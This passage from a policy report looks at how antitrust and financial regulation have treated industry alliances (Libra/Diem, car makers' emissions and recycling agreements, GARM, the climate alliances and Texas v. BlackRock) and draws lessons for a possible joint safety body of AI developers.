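- Only banks with federal deposit insurance should be able to issue payment stablecoins.
- Issuers should face limits on their affiliation with commercial companies.
- Congress should consider similar limits for companies that hold stablecoins for customers, and restrictions on their use of transaction data.
- Supervisors should be able to set standards that let different stablecoins work together.

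The report's description of a stablecoin with a huge existing customer base fitted Facebook's plans well, though the report does not single out Diem. Diem's choice of Silvergate as issuer largely met the first recommendation. The proposed limits on wallet providers would have been much harder to meet, because Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in late October 2021, was a commercial company that wanted to run a wallet. Diem could change its reserve and its issuer, but without Meta it would have lost its most obvious source of users.

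Competition policy influenced how officials thought about the project, but they proposed to address competition concerns through banking law, which in the United States has long separated banks from commercial companies. The report did not accuse Diem's members of an unlawful agreement or ask the Justice Department or the FTC to investigate them.

### The sale and the competing explanations

On January 31, 2022, the Diem Association sold its intellectual property and other assets to Silvergate's parent company. The price was $182 million, with $50 million in cash and $132 million in shares, according to CoinDesk. Stephane Kasriel, the head of Meta's wallet business, said the association, not Meta, had decided to sell, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

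The official reason, given in the Diem Association's *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey* (2022), was that talks with federal officials had shown that the project "could not move ahead." Levey said regulators had nevertheless responded well to the design, and he thought the November report had endorsed many of Diem's main features. He also mentioned the network's ban on anonymous transactions, which was meant to address the concern about money laundering.

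Levey had helped run those discussions, so he was in a good position to know that they had failed. He did not say which agencies had objected, or why. He was announcing a sale, which gave him an interest in presenting the technology as sound and the obstacle as external. His statement is therefore strong evidence that federal regulators ended the project, but weak evidence of their motives.

In a 2024 account quoted by Ledger Insights, Marcus said Powell had been ready to allow a limited launch until Janet Yellen, Mnuchin's successor at the Treasury, told him that approving it would be "political suicide". Marcus said the Federal Reserve then called the participating banks, and its general counsel read each one a statement to the effect that the Fed could not stop them from launching but was not comfortable with their doing so. He concluded that no legal or regulatory objections remained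 and that the decision was entirely political.

The conversation between Yellen and Powell is the weakest part of Marcus's account, because he was not there, and he advised readers to take his version with a grain of salt. He was better placed to learn about the calls to the banks, because the banks were Diem's partners and he ran Facebook's side of the project. But he had also helped create the project, and political hostility is a more comfortable explanation for its failure than a flaw in the plan or distrust of his employer.

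Marcus's claim that no regulatory objections remained is hard to accept in full. The November report identified gaps in federal authority over stablecoins, and officials could reasonably want Congress to fill them before a coin with access to billions of users went on sale. But the regulators' public explanations are also incomplete. By 2021 the project had dropped its plan for a new world currency, prohibited anonymous payments and found a supervised American bank to issue its coin. Officials still would not let it proceed, even though other companies were already selling dollar stablecoins. They most likely feared how quickly this one could grow and did not trust the company behind it. Those concerns are partly political and partly about financial risk, so Marcus and the regulators may each have been describing part of the same decision.

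### How much antitrust explains

Neither Levey's statement nor the quoted parts of Marcus's account cite antitrust as a reason the project ended. The best argument that it mattered is that it may have contributed to the payment companies' departure in autumn 2019. The Commission's questionnaire had reached all 28 founding members about two months earlier, and a company with doubts about Libra would not have wanted to risk another investigation. Visa's reference to regulatory expectations was broad enough to include competition law. Visa and Mastercard also knew from experience how expensive an antitrust dispute could become.

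None of the companies that publicly explained their departure mentioned the questionnaire. Most of the members that received it stayed, and new ones joined later. The senators who pressed Visa, Mastercard and Stripe most directly relied on financial regulation. Antitrust enforcement may have added a little to the general unease in 2019, but there is no good evidence that it changed any company's decision, and it does not explain why the project ended in 2022.

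Concern about Facebook's economic power explains considerably more of Libra's failure. Members of Congress raised it from the first hearings, and by November 2021 regulators were using it to argue for new legislation. Competition was therefore relevant to the failure. But an official can worry about a company's size without having found an antitrust violation, and in this case nobody with the power to bring a claim tried to prove one.

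Financial regulators could also stop Diem much more easily than an antitrust authority could have. Under Article 101 or Section 1, an antitrust authority would have needed evidence of an unlawful agreement, and the companies could have appealed. On Marcus's account, the Federal Reserve needed only to tell some banks that it was uncomfortable. Those banks depended on its goodwill for the rest of their business, as the payment companies had depended on their regulators two years earlier. Members of a consortium can therefore abandon a joint project under official pressure even when nobody has challenged the legality of their agreement.

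### Stablecoins after Diem

Comparing Libra with other stablecoins can help show whether the consortium itself was the obstacle. Hackett reported that an industry consortium called Centre was already issuing a dollar stablecoin, USD Coin, in 2019, while Libra was still trying to launch. Centre involved the cryptocurrency companies Circle and Coinbase, and Facebook had held quiet talks about joining it. Regulators did not prevent Centre from operating, though the two companies closed it in 2023 and Circle took sole control of the coin.

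Centre was far less threatening than Libra. It had few members, used a single currency and served mainly cryptocurrency traders. Its survival shows that American officials would tolerate joint control of a stablecoin, though perhaps not on the scale Facebook had planned. Some critics of Libra did object to the consortium itself. David Andolfatto, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, told Hackett that he was uneasy about a global consortium having so much power, because Libra's council could have changed the mix of currencies behind the coin. A consortium whose coin is backed only by dollars does not have that choice.

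The later Global Dollar Network is closer to Diem's final design. Paxos, a regulated issuer, launched it in November 2024 with partners that included the trading platforms Kraken and Robinhood. Paxos issues the coin, and the partners distribute it and share in the income. Diem had proposed a similar division of work between Silvergate and its members, but its members included Meta.

Congress finally provided a legal framework in the GENIUS Act, which became law on July 18, 2025. The U.S. Treasury (2026) describes it as a comprehensive set of rules for payment stablecoins, which issuers must redeem for a fixed amount of money. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Rise and Regulation of Payment Stablecoins* (2026) explains that the Act determines who may issue these coins and how issuers must manage their reserves. The Act is more permissive than the 2021 recommendations because it lets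 approved companies other than banks issue payment stablecoins.

The Act does not forbid competitors from backing a stablecoin together, but it is much stricter about companies like Facebook. A publicly traded company whose main business is not finance cannot issue a payment stablecoin, directly or through a subsidiary, unless a committee of senior financial officials agrees unanimously. The committee must be satisfied about the risks to the financial system, the company's use of customers' transaction data, and its tying of the coin to other products.

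## Car makers that agreed on pollution technology

No authority ruled on whether the Libra Association's rules broke competition law, but authorities have been more decisive about car makers that agreed on pollution control and recycling. Those agreements are closer to a joint release standard than Libra was, because they concerned how soon, or how well, competing companies would use a technology.

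### Smog devices in the United States

By the late 1960s, car exhaust caused about 60% of American air pollution, and the federal government had encouraged car makers to work together on devices to reduce it. Time's *Autos* reported that the Justice Department believed the companies had instead worked together to impede pollution control. In January 1969 the department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to delay the devices, according to The Pop History Dig, a popular history website.

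The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described the Section 1 charge in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), its opinion on the later settlement. The companies had allegedly agreed to eliminate competition in researching, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents on it from outsiders.

Much of their cooperation was ordinary research-sharing. A 1955 agreement gave the car makers licences to one another's patents on the devices, and they also exchanged technical reports. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), which revised the court's order in the case, lists these reports over more than 20 pages, on subjects from catalytic converters to engine idling. Such sharing can save companies from repeating each other's work, but a company that has to share its inventions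 gains little by inventing first. If the companies also agree on when to install a device, none of them has to worry that a competitor will sell cleaner cars sooner.

A grand jury investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment. After eight months of negotiation, the parties settled the civil suit in October 1969 through a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. The government therefore never had to prove its case, and the companies admitted nothing. Several states and cities tried to block the settlement, because a judgment against the car makers would have helped them claim triple damages, but the judge refused to let them join the case. Washington and 14 other states then asked the Supreme Court for permission to bring their own suit against the companies (State of Washington, *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint*, 1970).

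The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission-control technology and from taking joint positions before regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). In a 1973 ruling in the private lawsuits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the court treated it as undisputed that the decree had effectively prohibited the conduct at issue.

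The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California loosened these terms in November 1982, with the consent of both sides. The new order let the car makers do joint research and submit joint statements to regulators again. They had to send the Justice Department copies of certain agreements, including any that restricted publicity about their research. They still could not agree to delay installing a device, or "otherwise restrain individual decisions as to installation dates". The order expired after five years.

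The case ended in a settlement, so it shows what the Justice Department considered illegal but not whether a court would have agreed. By the time of the 1982 changes, the government was willing to accept much of the information-sharing it had once prohibited, but not an agreement on timing. The case also shows that companies can't treat official encouragement to cooperate as permission for everything they agree to.

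### AdBlue tanks in Europe

The European Commission's case against Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen went further, ending in a formal finding that the companies had broken the law. It concerned a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution. The car carries AdBlue in a separate tank, which the driver has to refill from time to time.

Engineers from the three groups discussed the system at regular technical meetings. According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), the Polish text of the official summary, they agreed on June 25, 2009 to use small AdBlue tanks with a range of 10,000 km between refills. They assumed a car would consume 0.8 to 1.0 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 km, so most cars would need a tank of 8 to 10 litres.

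These numbers limited how well a car could clean its exhaust. If an engineer used 1.5 litres of fluid per 1,000 km to remove more nitrogen oxides, a 10-litre tank would run dry after about 6,700 km, and a range of 10,000 km would require 15 litres. The companies knew that more fluid could clean the exhaust better than the law required in some driving conditions, but they signalled to one another that they would not try to do better than the standards in force. They also exchanged information about tank sizes, ranges and assumed consumption in particular models.

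The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, so it didn't have to prove any effect on the market. Article 101 lists limiting technical development as an example of a forbidden agreement, but the Commission had never before fined a cartel on that ground alone. The companies had not coordinated prices, costs or quantities. *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, by the Italian law firm Portolano Cavallo, explains why the Commission still saw a loss of competition. Car makers advertise their environmental performance, and the companies' own documents showed they thought customers cared how often the tank needed refilling.

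On July 8, 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. All three admitted the infringement in a settlement. The Commission cut the fines by 20% because the legal theory was new, though Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* reports that BMW considered the reduction far too small.

Volkswagen and BMW never carried out the plan, but that is no defence to a restriction by object. PBS's *EU fines German car makers 1 billion over emission collusion* quotes a Volkswagen statement that the actual tanks were two to three times as big as the ones discussed. BMW even fitted two tanks in most of its vehicles, according to the BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*. The Commission accepted that the tanks were much larger and that the companies had abandoned a uniform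 size by October 2014. A shared safety body could therefore be liable for a rule that its members agreed on and then ignored.

The Commission did not object to everything the engineers had discussed. It dropped its accusations about filters for petrol cars for lack of evidence. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the companies from its competition department, lists other kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to pursue:

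- **Filler necks:** A standard opening for the AdBlue tank let drivers use any bottle or pump, and did not appear to make the cleaning system less effective.
- **Dosing software:** The companies could develop a common software platform because each one still had to supply the data for its own models.
- **Choice of technology:** They could concentrate their joint work on liquid systems as long as each remained free to develop and sell alternatives.
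- **Refilling network:** They could discuss how to supply AdBlue across Europe if they shared the demand data only in anonymised and aggregated form.
- **Lobbying:** They could prepare a common position on future emissions laws but not use those discussions to coordinate their conduct in the market.

The letter gives the department's opinion and is not a formal Commission decision, so it carries less legal weight than the fines. It is still unusually useful to anyone planning a shared safety body because it distinguishes lawful from unlawful cooperation within a single project. The companies could agree on how the device's parts fitted together, but not on how well it would clean the exhaust.

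### The California emissions agreement

An agreement to pollute less can also lead to an antitrust inquiry. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet stricter emissions targets than the Trump administration wanted. The four had about 30% of the US car market, according to a blog post from ICLE (2020). The Justice Department began an antitrust investigation that autumn.

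A company can make a deal with a regulator without agreeing to anything with its competitors. Justice Department officials wanted to know whether the four car makers had settled the outlines of their emissions deal with California among themselves, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ drops antitrust probe of auto makers in CA emissions deal*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. On February 7, 2020, the department told the companies that it had closed the inquiry without taking action, Shepardson (2020) reported for Reuters in *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*. It had not found that they broke the law, according to AP's *Feds End CA-Auto Antitrust Probe*.

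We can't infer much about the law from that conclusion. The department may have found that each company dealt with California separately, or that they had some contact but it was harmless. Closing an inquiry also creates no precedent. The companies' promises were easy to defend, though, because an emissions standard only limits how much a car may pollute. A company that meets it can still build a cleaner car and advertise the difference.

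Some people suspected that the inquiry had little to do with competition. The agreement undercut the administration's plan to relax national rules, and officials had dismissed it as a "PR stunt". When the inquiry closed, The Japan Times' *Trump administration closes antitrust probe carmakers emissions pact* (2020) reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the closure a defeat for the president's "weaponization of federal agencies". The timing makes his suspicion understandable but does not prove it. AI developers that adopted a stricter standard than the government wanted could face a similar inquiry, and they would have to answer the government's questions whatever its motives.

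### Silence about recycling

On April 1, 2025, the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced fines over the recycling of old cars. The Commission fined 15 car makers and the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) about €458 million, according to Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million over end-of-life vehicles recycling*. The CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case* reports that it fined ten manufacturers and two trade associations a total of £77.7 million. Mercedes-Benz had reported the cartel and paid no fine to either authority.

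The car makers in this case ran a conventional cartel in which they agreed not to pay the companies that recycled their customers' old vehicles. They also agreed to restrict their advertising. EU law required that at least 85% of a new car be recyclable and 95% recoverable, a broader measure that includes burning material for energy, and the car makers agreed not to advertise that they had exceeded these minimums. From 2007 they also agreed not to disclose how much recycled material their new cars contained, although Renault insisted on an exception for itself.

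The CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), the full British decision, shows how the agreement worked for 15 years without formal enforcement. A document called the "ELV Charta" (ELV means end-of-life vehicle) recorded an aim to "avoid competitive race" in publishing recycling data. Companies complained when a competitor broke the agreement. In 2012, a Jaguar Land Rover employee noticed a brochure describing another company's car as about 95% recyclable and wrote to that company and ACEA. A Volkswagen employee replied that the claim was a translation error and would soon be corrected.

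The industry had some idea of the legal risk. In 2010 ACEA put off formally approving the Charta because it "may create problems in the context of antitrust considerations", but its members kept using the document.

Their reasons were not all cynical. An employee who handled recycling policy for Opel, then part of General Motors, told investigators that the companies feared they would keep exaggerating to outdo one another until someone claimed to recycle more than 100% of a car. Such claims might have made the whole industry look irresponsible. But a common method of calculating the recycling figures would have dealt with exaggeration and still let each company publish its own result.

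The CMA held that it could find a restriction by object despite the companies' other aims, and even though few customers had chosen a car for its recyclability. It reasoned that buyers might have taken more interest if they had known more, and that the silence could have weakened the companies' incentive to improve. It did not examine whether this had happened, and some car makers submitted evidence that they had kept investing in recycling. The decision therefore does not establish that the agreement, though unlawful, made any car worse.

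### A common ceiling and a common minimum

The AdBlue and advertising agreements both set a common ceiling, a level that no company would try, or claim, to exceed. A common minimum, by contrast, is a level that every company must reach but may exceed, and the European Commission letter gives an example from the AdBlue case. The car makers had jointly written specifications for parts of the cleaning system. The department had no objection because these set minimum quality requirements and "each party remains free to define further-reaching requirements".

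Under a ceiling, a company gains nothing from better technology because it has promised not to use or advertise the advantage, whereas under a minimum it can still win customers by doing better. AI developers would be setting a minimum if they agreed that each would run at least certain tests for dangerous capabilities, and a ceiling if they agreed that nobody would run more tests than the others or publish better results.

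The 85% recycling target was a legal minimum, but the car makers turned it into a ceiling by agreeing that none of them would claim a higher figure. The CMA quotes a note from around 2002 that gives one motive. According to the note, producers should not exceed the targets, "to prevent revision of these targets", and any company whose figures came out too high should recalculate them. AI developers might have the same reason to stay close to a common standard if they expected governments to turn the best developer's results into next year's requirement.

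Release thresholds fit this distinction less neatly. They set a minimum for safety, but they also limit speed, since no developer may release a model before it passes. The AdBlue agreement had benefits too. Smaller tanks made cars lighter, which reduced fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions, and left more room for other parts. The European Commission acknowledged these benefits and still found a restriction by object. AI developers therefore can't make a joint release standard lawful just by calling it a minimum, because an authority will also look at what they have agreed to stop competing on.

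The developers could object that an agreed delay gives users a better product. This argument has some force, and the car cases do not refute it. The German car makers agreed to hold back protective technology, while a release threshold would hold back a risky product until the protection was ready. More competition among the car makers would probably have meant cleaner air, but more competition among AI developers might mean less testing.

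But not every user would agree that the later product was better. Some would accept more risk to get a model sooner, and an agreement among all the leading developers would take that choice away. In Europe, the companies would also have to satisfy Article 101(3), which would be hard if a developer could make the same safety improvements without an agreed delay.

The objection is most convincing when the delay depends directly on the improvement. If developers agreed not to release models before a certain date, a company that finished its safety work early would have to wait for the others, and its users would gain nothing from the extra months. If they agreed on a test instead, each company could release its model as soon as it passed, and would have a reason to solve the safety problem before its competitors. American car makers worked under a similar rule after 1982, when they could research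 pollution devices together but had to decide separately when to install them.

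## Alliances that broke up under antitrust threats: advertisers, insurers and banks

The AdBlue and recycling cases ended in formal findings that companies had broken the law. Between 2023 and 2025, an advertisers' group and several climate alliances of insurers, banks and asset managers closed, suspended their work or lost their largest members after antitrust threats, without any formal finding or court ruling that they had broken the law. Membership was voluntary, so companies could easily leave.

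### The advertisers' common standard

The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body based in Belgium, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Large brands did not want their advertisements next to such material. Each online platform defined harmful content differently, so GARM published common definitions. Its "brand safety floor" described content that should carry no advertising, in categories such as terrorism, hate speech and, from 2022, misinformation. GARM sorted content above the floor by risk, and each advertiser could decide how much risk to accept.

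Advertisers also used GARM to bargain with platforms over safety, according to Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit*. A platform can ignore a complaint about hate speech more easily when it comes from one customer than when it comes from many of its biggest customers. GARM was therefore useful to advertisers, but acting together also made them look like they were organizing a group boycott.

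In July 2024, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published the staff report *GARM's Harm*, which drew on GARM's internal emails. It argued that members had coordinated boycotts of platforms and news outlets, including Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and had probably broken antitrust law. A congressional committee cannot rule on whether they did, but it can demand documents, and anyone planning a lawsuit can use what it publishes.

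Musk's company, by then called X, sued the WFA and several advertisers on August 6. According to The Star's *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026), X alleged that they had worked through GARM to withhold "billions of dollars in advertising revenue" and had acted against their own economic interests. Courts may infer an agreement when a company does something that would make little sense unless its competitors did it too. Two days after X sued, the WFA told its members that it was closing GARM. It denied wrongdoing and said the allegations had drained GARM's limited resources.

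No judge had yet considered the case when the WFA closed GARM. GARM was a small non-profit project, while X was claiming billions of dollars and could have won triple damages. Even if the WFA was sure to win, it would have had to pay lawyers for years. Its members could still keep their advertisements away from violent or hateful content by using their own rules. GARM's largest members never had to decide whether to leave, because the WFA closed the project first. The lawsuit continued after the closure, with the WFA still a defendant.

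### X loses, but the advertising agencies settle

Judge Jane Boyle of the federal court in Dallas dismissed X's case on March 26, 2026. "X has not stated an antitrust injury," she wrote, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. A private plaintiff must show that weakened competition harmed it, not just that it lost money. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods, quotes her as saying that X complained only that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X." Boyle also considered whether the alleged conspiracy was meant to help other social media companies. X had not shown that it let them corner the market, according to MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed* (2026).

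The advertisers had also argued that each of them decided for itself where to spend its money. Boyle's ruling does not establish that they did, because she found that the claim failed even if everything X alleged was true. A similar lawsuit by Rumble, a video platform, failed in the same federal district, partly because the court had no jurisdiction over the defendants, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit*.

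The WFA settled with X on July 29, four months after winning in the trial court. The headline of MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit* (2026) reports a pledge not to restart GARM. X is still pursuing ten advertisers in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, where it calls their conduct an "unusually brazen group boycott" (MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026)). The advertisers reply that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

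The federal government had more success against the advertising agencies, which buy space for advertisers. On April 15, 2026, less than three weeks after X lost, the FTC and eight states filed a complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, along with proposed settlements. Omnicom and IPG had accepted a similar order in September 2025 as part of their merger. The sixth large agency, Havas, settled in June 2026 (MLex's *Havas settles with US FTC over 'brand safety' standards* (2026)).

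Unlike X, the FTC argued that agencies ought to compete for clients by offering better or cheaper tools for avoiding unsuitable content, and that they stopped competing on that part of their service when they agreed on a common floor. According to State AG Report's *FTC, Republican AGs Settle "Brand Safety" Collusion Case*, the complaint claimed that the shared standard let them act as a "single entity". On this theory, the first victims were the agencies' own clients, who could not choose a different standard. As a government agency, the FTC also did not have to show that it had suffered an antitrust injury, which X had failed to do.

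Still, the FTC never had to prove any of this. WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) approved its settlement "without trial or adjudication of any issue of fact or law". For ten years, WPP may not agree with other agencies to limit business with a publisher because of its news or political content. It also may not rank publishers by political viewpoint for its own use, unless a client asks it to. The second restriction goes further than Section 1, which covers only agreements, so a company that settles can end up with less freedom than the law would have left it.

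The FTC's case weakens the argument that a common minimum standard is safe. GARM's floor was such a standard, like the quality requirements for car parts that the European Commission's competition department accepted. Advertising agencies could be stricter, but the alleged agreement stopped them from offering clients a looser standard. A joint release threshold would limit choice in the same way. However, the FTC mainly worried that agencies had used the label "misinformation" to cut off money from disfavoured political views, and it might have cared less about a common rule on piracy. AI developers would find it easier to defend a joint test for help with biological weapons than one for political bias.

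### The insurers and the letter from 23 states

Insurers took antitrust risk seriously before anyone sued them. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which the United Nations helped to set up in 2021, asked its members to bring the greenhouse gas emissions linked to their insurance business to net zero by 2050, with any remaining emissions balanced by removals from the air. Each insurer set its own targets and could meet them by helping clients cut emissions or by refusing to insure some of them. But if many large insurers had refused to cover the same coal company, it could have accused them of a boycott.

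Munich Re, one of the eight founders, left at the end of March 2023. It said insurers could do so little together without material antitrust risk that it could pursue its climate goals more effectively alone. Zurich and Hannover Re followed in April. On May 15, the attorneys general of 23 US states wrote to the alliance's members, warning that their commitments might break antitrust law and asking for documents. AXA, Allianz, SCOR and Swiss Re had all left by the end of the month.

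Every company that received the letter needed lawyers to answer it, even though it was not a lawsuit. State attorneys general can also seek triple damages for their residents, and insurers need state regulators' permission to do business. Members who accepted those risks got a common way of measuring emissions and some public credit for setting targets, but an insurer could keep its targets after it left. Six of the eight founders soon left, which made the remaining members more conspicuous and the alliance less influential. In July 2023 the alliance stopped requiring members to set targets, but the large insurers did not return. The alliance closed in 2024, and a UN forum that required no such commitments replaced it.

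The insurers' alliance gives the best evidence of these cases that antitrust risk drove companies away. Munich Re cited antitrust risk as its reason for leaving, and it left before the states had written their letter. But companies may prefer to give a legal explanation rather than admit that a promise has become inconvenient. The members' first targets were due that July, so an insurer with doubts about them had a good reason to leave in the spring.

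### The banks wait until after the election

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted longer. Its members promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. In October 2022, 19 states demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their part in it. All six stayed for another two years, then left within about a month of each other, starting with Goldman Sachs on December 6, 2024 and ending with JPMorgan on January 7, 2025.

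By then, Donald Trump had won the presidential election, which made federal agencies more likely to join the states' campaign, and Texas had just sued three asset managers over similar climate alliances. The departing banks mostly said they would continue their own climate work, and did not blame antitrust. The legal risk had existed since at least 2022 and had not been enough to make them leave. The election probably mattered more, because banks deal with federal regulators on many matters and could expect trouble well beyond one lawsuit.

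In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the alliance's main commitment, hoping to keep it together. HSBC left in July anyway, and Barclays and UBS followed in August. The alliance paused its work and announced on October 3 that its members had voted to end it. It still had more than 100 members, but much of its value had come from including the banks that finance the most business, and a smaller bank gained little from staying after those banks left. Its guidance on setting targets remained available, so a bank could keep using the method without being a member.

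### Texas v. BlackRock

The case against the asset managers has gone further than any other over the climate alliances. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024. These companies invest other people's savings, and together they own large stakes in most big American companies. The states alleged that the three companies had used their stakes to make coal producers cut output, which raised prices. In their complaint, the states cited the companies' membership of two climate groups, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative and Climate Action 100+, as "substantial evidence" of an agreement, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. The FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the states in May 2025, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

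On August 1, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case proceed, including claims under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which restricts buying and using shares in ways that may substantially lessen competition. According to MLex, the three companies together owned roughly 24 to 34% of most of the nine coal producers at issue. They had made public climate commitments and had voted against directors of coal companies that disclosed too little about climate risk. Kernodle accepted, at this stage, that coal output had fallen and prices had risen in some markets between 2019 and 2022.

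Kernodle's reasoning about agreement is the part of his ruling that matters most for AI developers. Besides parallel conduct, the states needed "plus factors", circumstances that make a hidden agreement more likely. He accepted the companies' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as one. Frontier AI developers have often said in public that advanced AI could be very dangerous. A plaintiff could treat those statements as evidence of a common motive for slowing down together, even if the developers simply believe what they say.

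The asset managers also argued that joining the climate groups was as innocent as joining a trade association. Kernodle disagreed because these groups required commitments from their members. A shared safety body would be closer to an ordinary trade association if it only circulated research than if its members had to promise to follow a joint release standard.

The states still have to prove that the asset managers did anything wrong, because Kernodle ruled on the basis that "the court must assume that Plaintiffs' allegations are true", as ESG Dive reports. BlackRock says that coal production fell because power plants had needed less coal for years. It called the states' theory "absurd" in a statement quoted by S&P Global (2025). If falling demand explains the decline, the states may be unable to show that the alliances affected output or prices.

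Vanguard settled in February 2026, agreeing to pay $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also promised that for five years it would neither advise companies to cut carbon emissions nor take part in any organisation that requires its members to make climate commitments. BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. In March they asked the court to dismiss claims based on electricity prices, arguing that too many steps separate their investments from households' electricity bills. According to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026), the states replied that only Iowa and Nebraska want damages for such indirect buyers.

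No ruling on that request had come to light by early December 2026, and Texas, the lead plaintiff, may soon reconsider the case. Ken Paxton, who brought it as attorney general, is leaving office, and his elected successor, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*). The other states could continue without Texas.

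### Why members leave before a judgment

A company might leave an alliance even if it believes the alliance is legal. To take invented numbers, suppose its lawyers see a 5% chance of losing a case over $400 million in damages. The court would triple the damages to $1.2 billion, so the expected loss is $60 million. If defending the case costs another $20 million, membership has to be worth more than $80 million to justify the risk, and few companies could value membership in a climate alliance that highly.

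Under US antitrust law, a plaintiff can collect the full damages from any one member of a conspiracy, and that member can't make the others pay a share. If some defendants settle cheaply, those who stay in the case may have to cover most of the remaining damages. This gives companies a reason to settle early and makes a large, rich company the most attractive target.

Leaving an alliance does not cancel liability for what a company did as a member. Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in December 2022, and Texas sued it almost two years later. But leaving limits any future damages, and it can also bring political rewards. Texas had blacklisted BlackRock under a 2021 law against doing state business with companies that shun fossil fuels, and removed it from the list in 2025 after BlackRock pulled back from the climate alliances. In May 2026, while Texas was still suing the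 company, BlackRock's chief executive appeared with the state's governor to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians (Bernd 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid*).

Visa, Mastercard and Stripe had similarly left Libra in October 2019, but under pressure from financial regulation, whereas Munich Re cited antitrust. Libra replaced some of the members it lost because other companies still hoped to profit from the currency. The climate alliances had no product to sell, so they had less to offer potential replacements for a large bank or insurer.

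A shared safety body would have only a few important members, and a joint release standard could have little effect if one of them left. Each developer would also have a commercial reason to leave, since it could then release models sooner than the others. Members would be more likely to stay if the body gave them something they could not get alone, such as early warning of dangerous behaviour that a competitor had found.

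### Real collusion or lawful cooperation

Supporters of these legal threats say the threats broke up real collusion. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the ad agencies' agreement had harmed both the advertising market and the "marketplace of ideas". On this view, good intentions made the alliances more dangerous, because companies felt free to coordinate openly in ways they would never have tried with prices. The members' quick departures might then suggest that they knew their position was weak.

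Opponents of the antitrust threats think they destroyed legal cooperation. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content* argues that companies which avoid extremist content are making ordinary business decisions. The insurers and banks set their own targets and could leave when they liked. They also left quickly, as one would expect of innocent companies facing large legal bills. A profitable cartel is usually worth defending, so the fact that these companies gave up their alliances without much of a fight suggests the alliances were not making them much money. An agreement can still be illegal, however, even if its members gain only a better reputation from it.

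The court rulings so far do not settle the argument. Boyle's dismissal favours the advertisers only on whether X suffered the right kind of harm, and the Fifth Circuit could reverse it. Kernodle's ruling supports the states' claim that public commitments and similar conduct can be enough to take a case towards trial, but leaves open whether the asset managers agreed on anything or affected the price of coal. The orders against the advertising agencies are settlements, and no court ruled on whether the insurers' or banks' alliances were legal. The collusion theory therefore has enough support to make such alliances expensive to defend, but nobody has proved it in court against any of them.

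## Private safety rules and public supervision, from engineers to FINRA

The advertisers, insurers and banks all had a public purpose for their common rules, but no court decided whether that purpose could make their rules lawful. The Supreme Court had addressed that question in 1978, when it ruled against a society of engineers that argued competition among its members would endanger the public. American law lets competitors write rules for their own market, but a sincere concern for safety has never been enough to make those rules lawful.

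### The engineers' safety defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers, who designed bridges, factories and other structures for clients. From 1964 its code of ethics forbade members to bid against one another. Engineers could not give a client any figure that would allow a price comparison, whether in dollars, working days or a percentage of construction costs, until the client had picked an engineer to negotiate with. If the client insisted on a figure before then, the engineer had to withdraw. Clients therefore chose an engineer by background and reputation, and discussed the fee afterwards.

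The government sued under Section 1 in 1972. The society admitted the facts but argued that the ban protected the public. It said that designing something safe and economical takes a lot of testing and calculation, and that an engineer who won a job with a very low bid would be tempted to skip some of it. The trial court refused to consider whether competition led to worse engineering, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether that refusal was a mistake.

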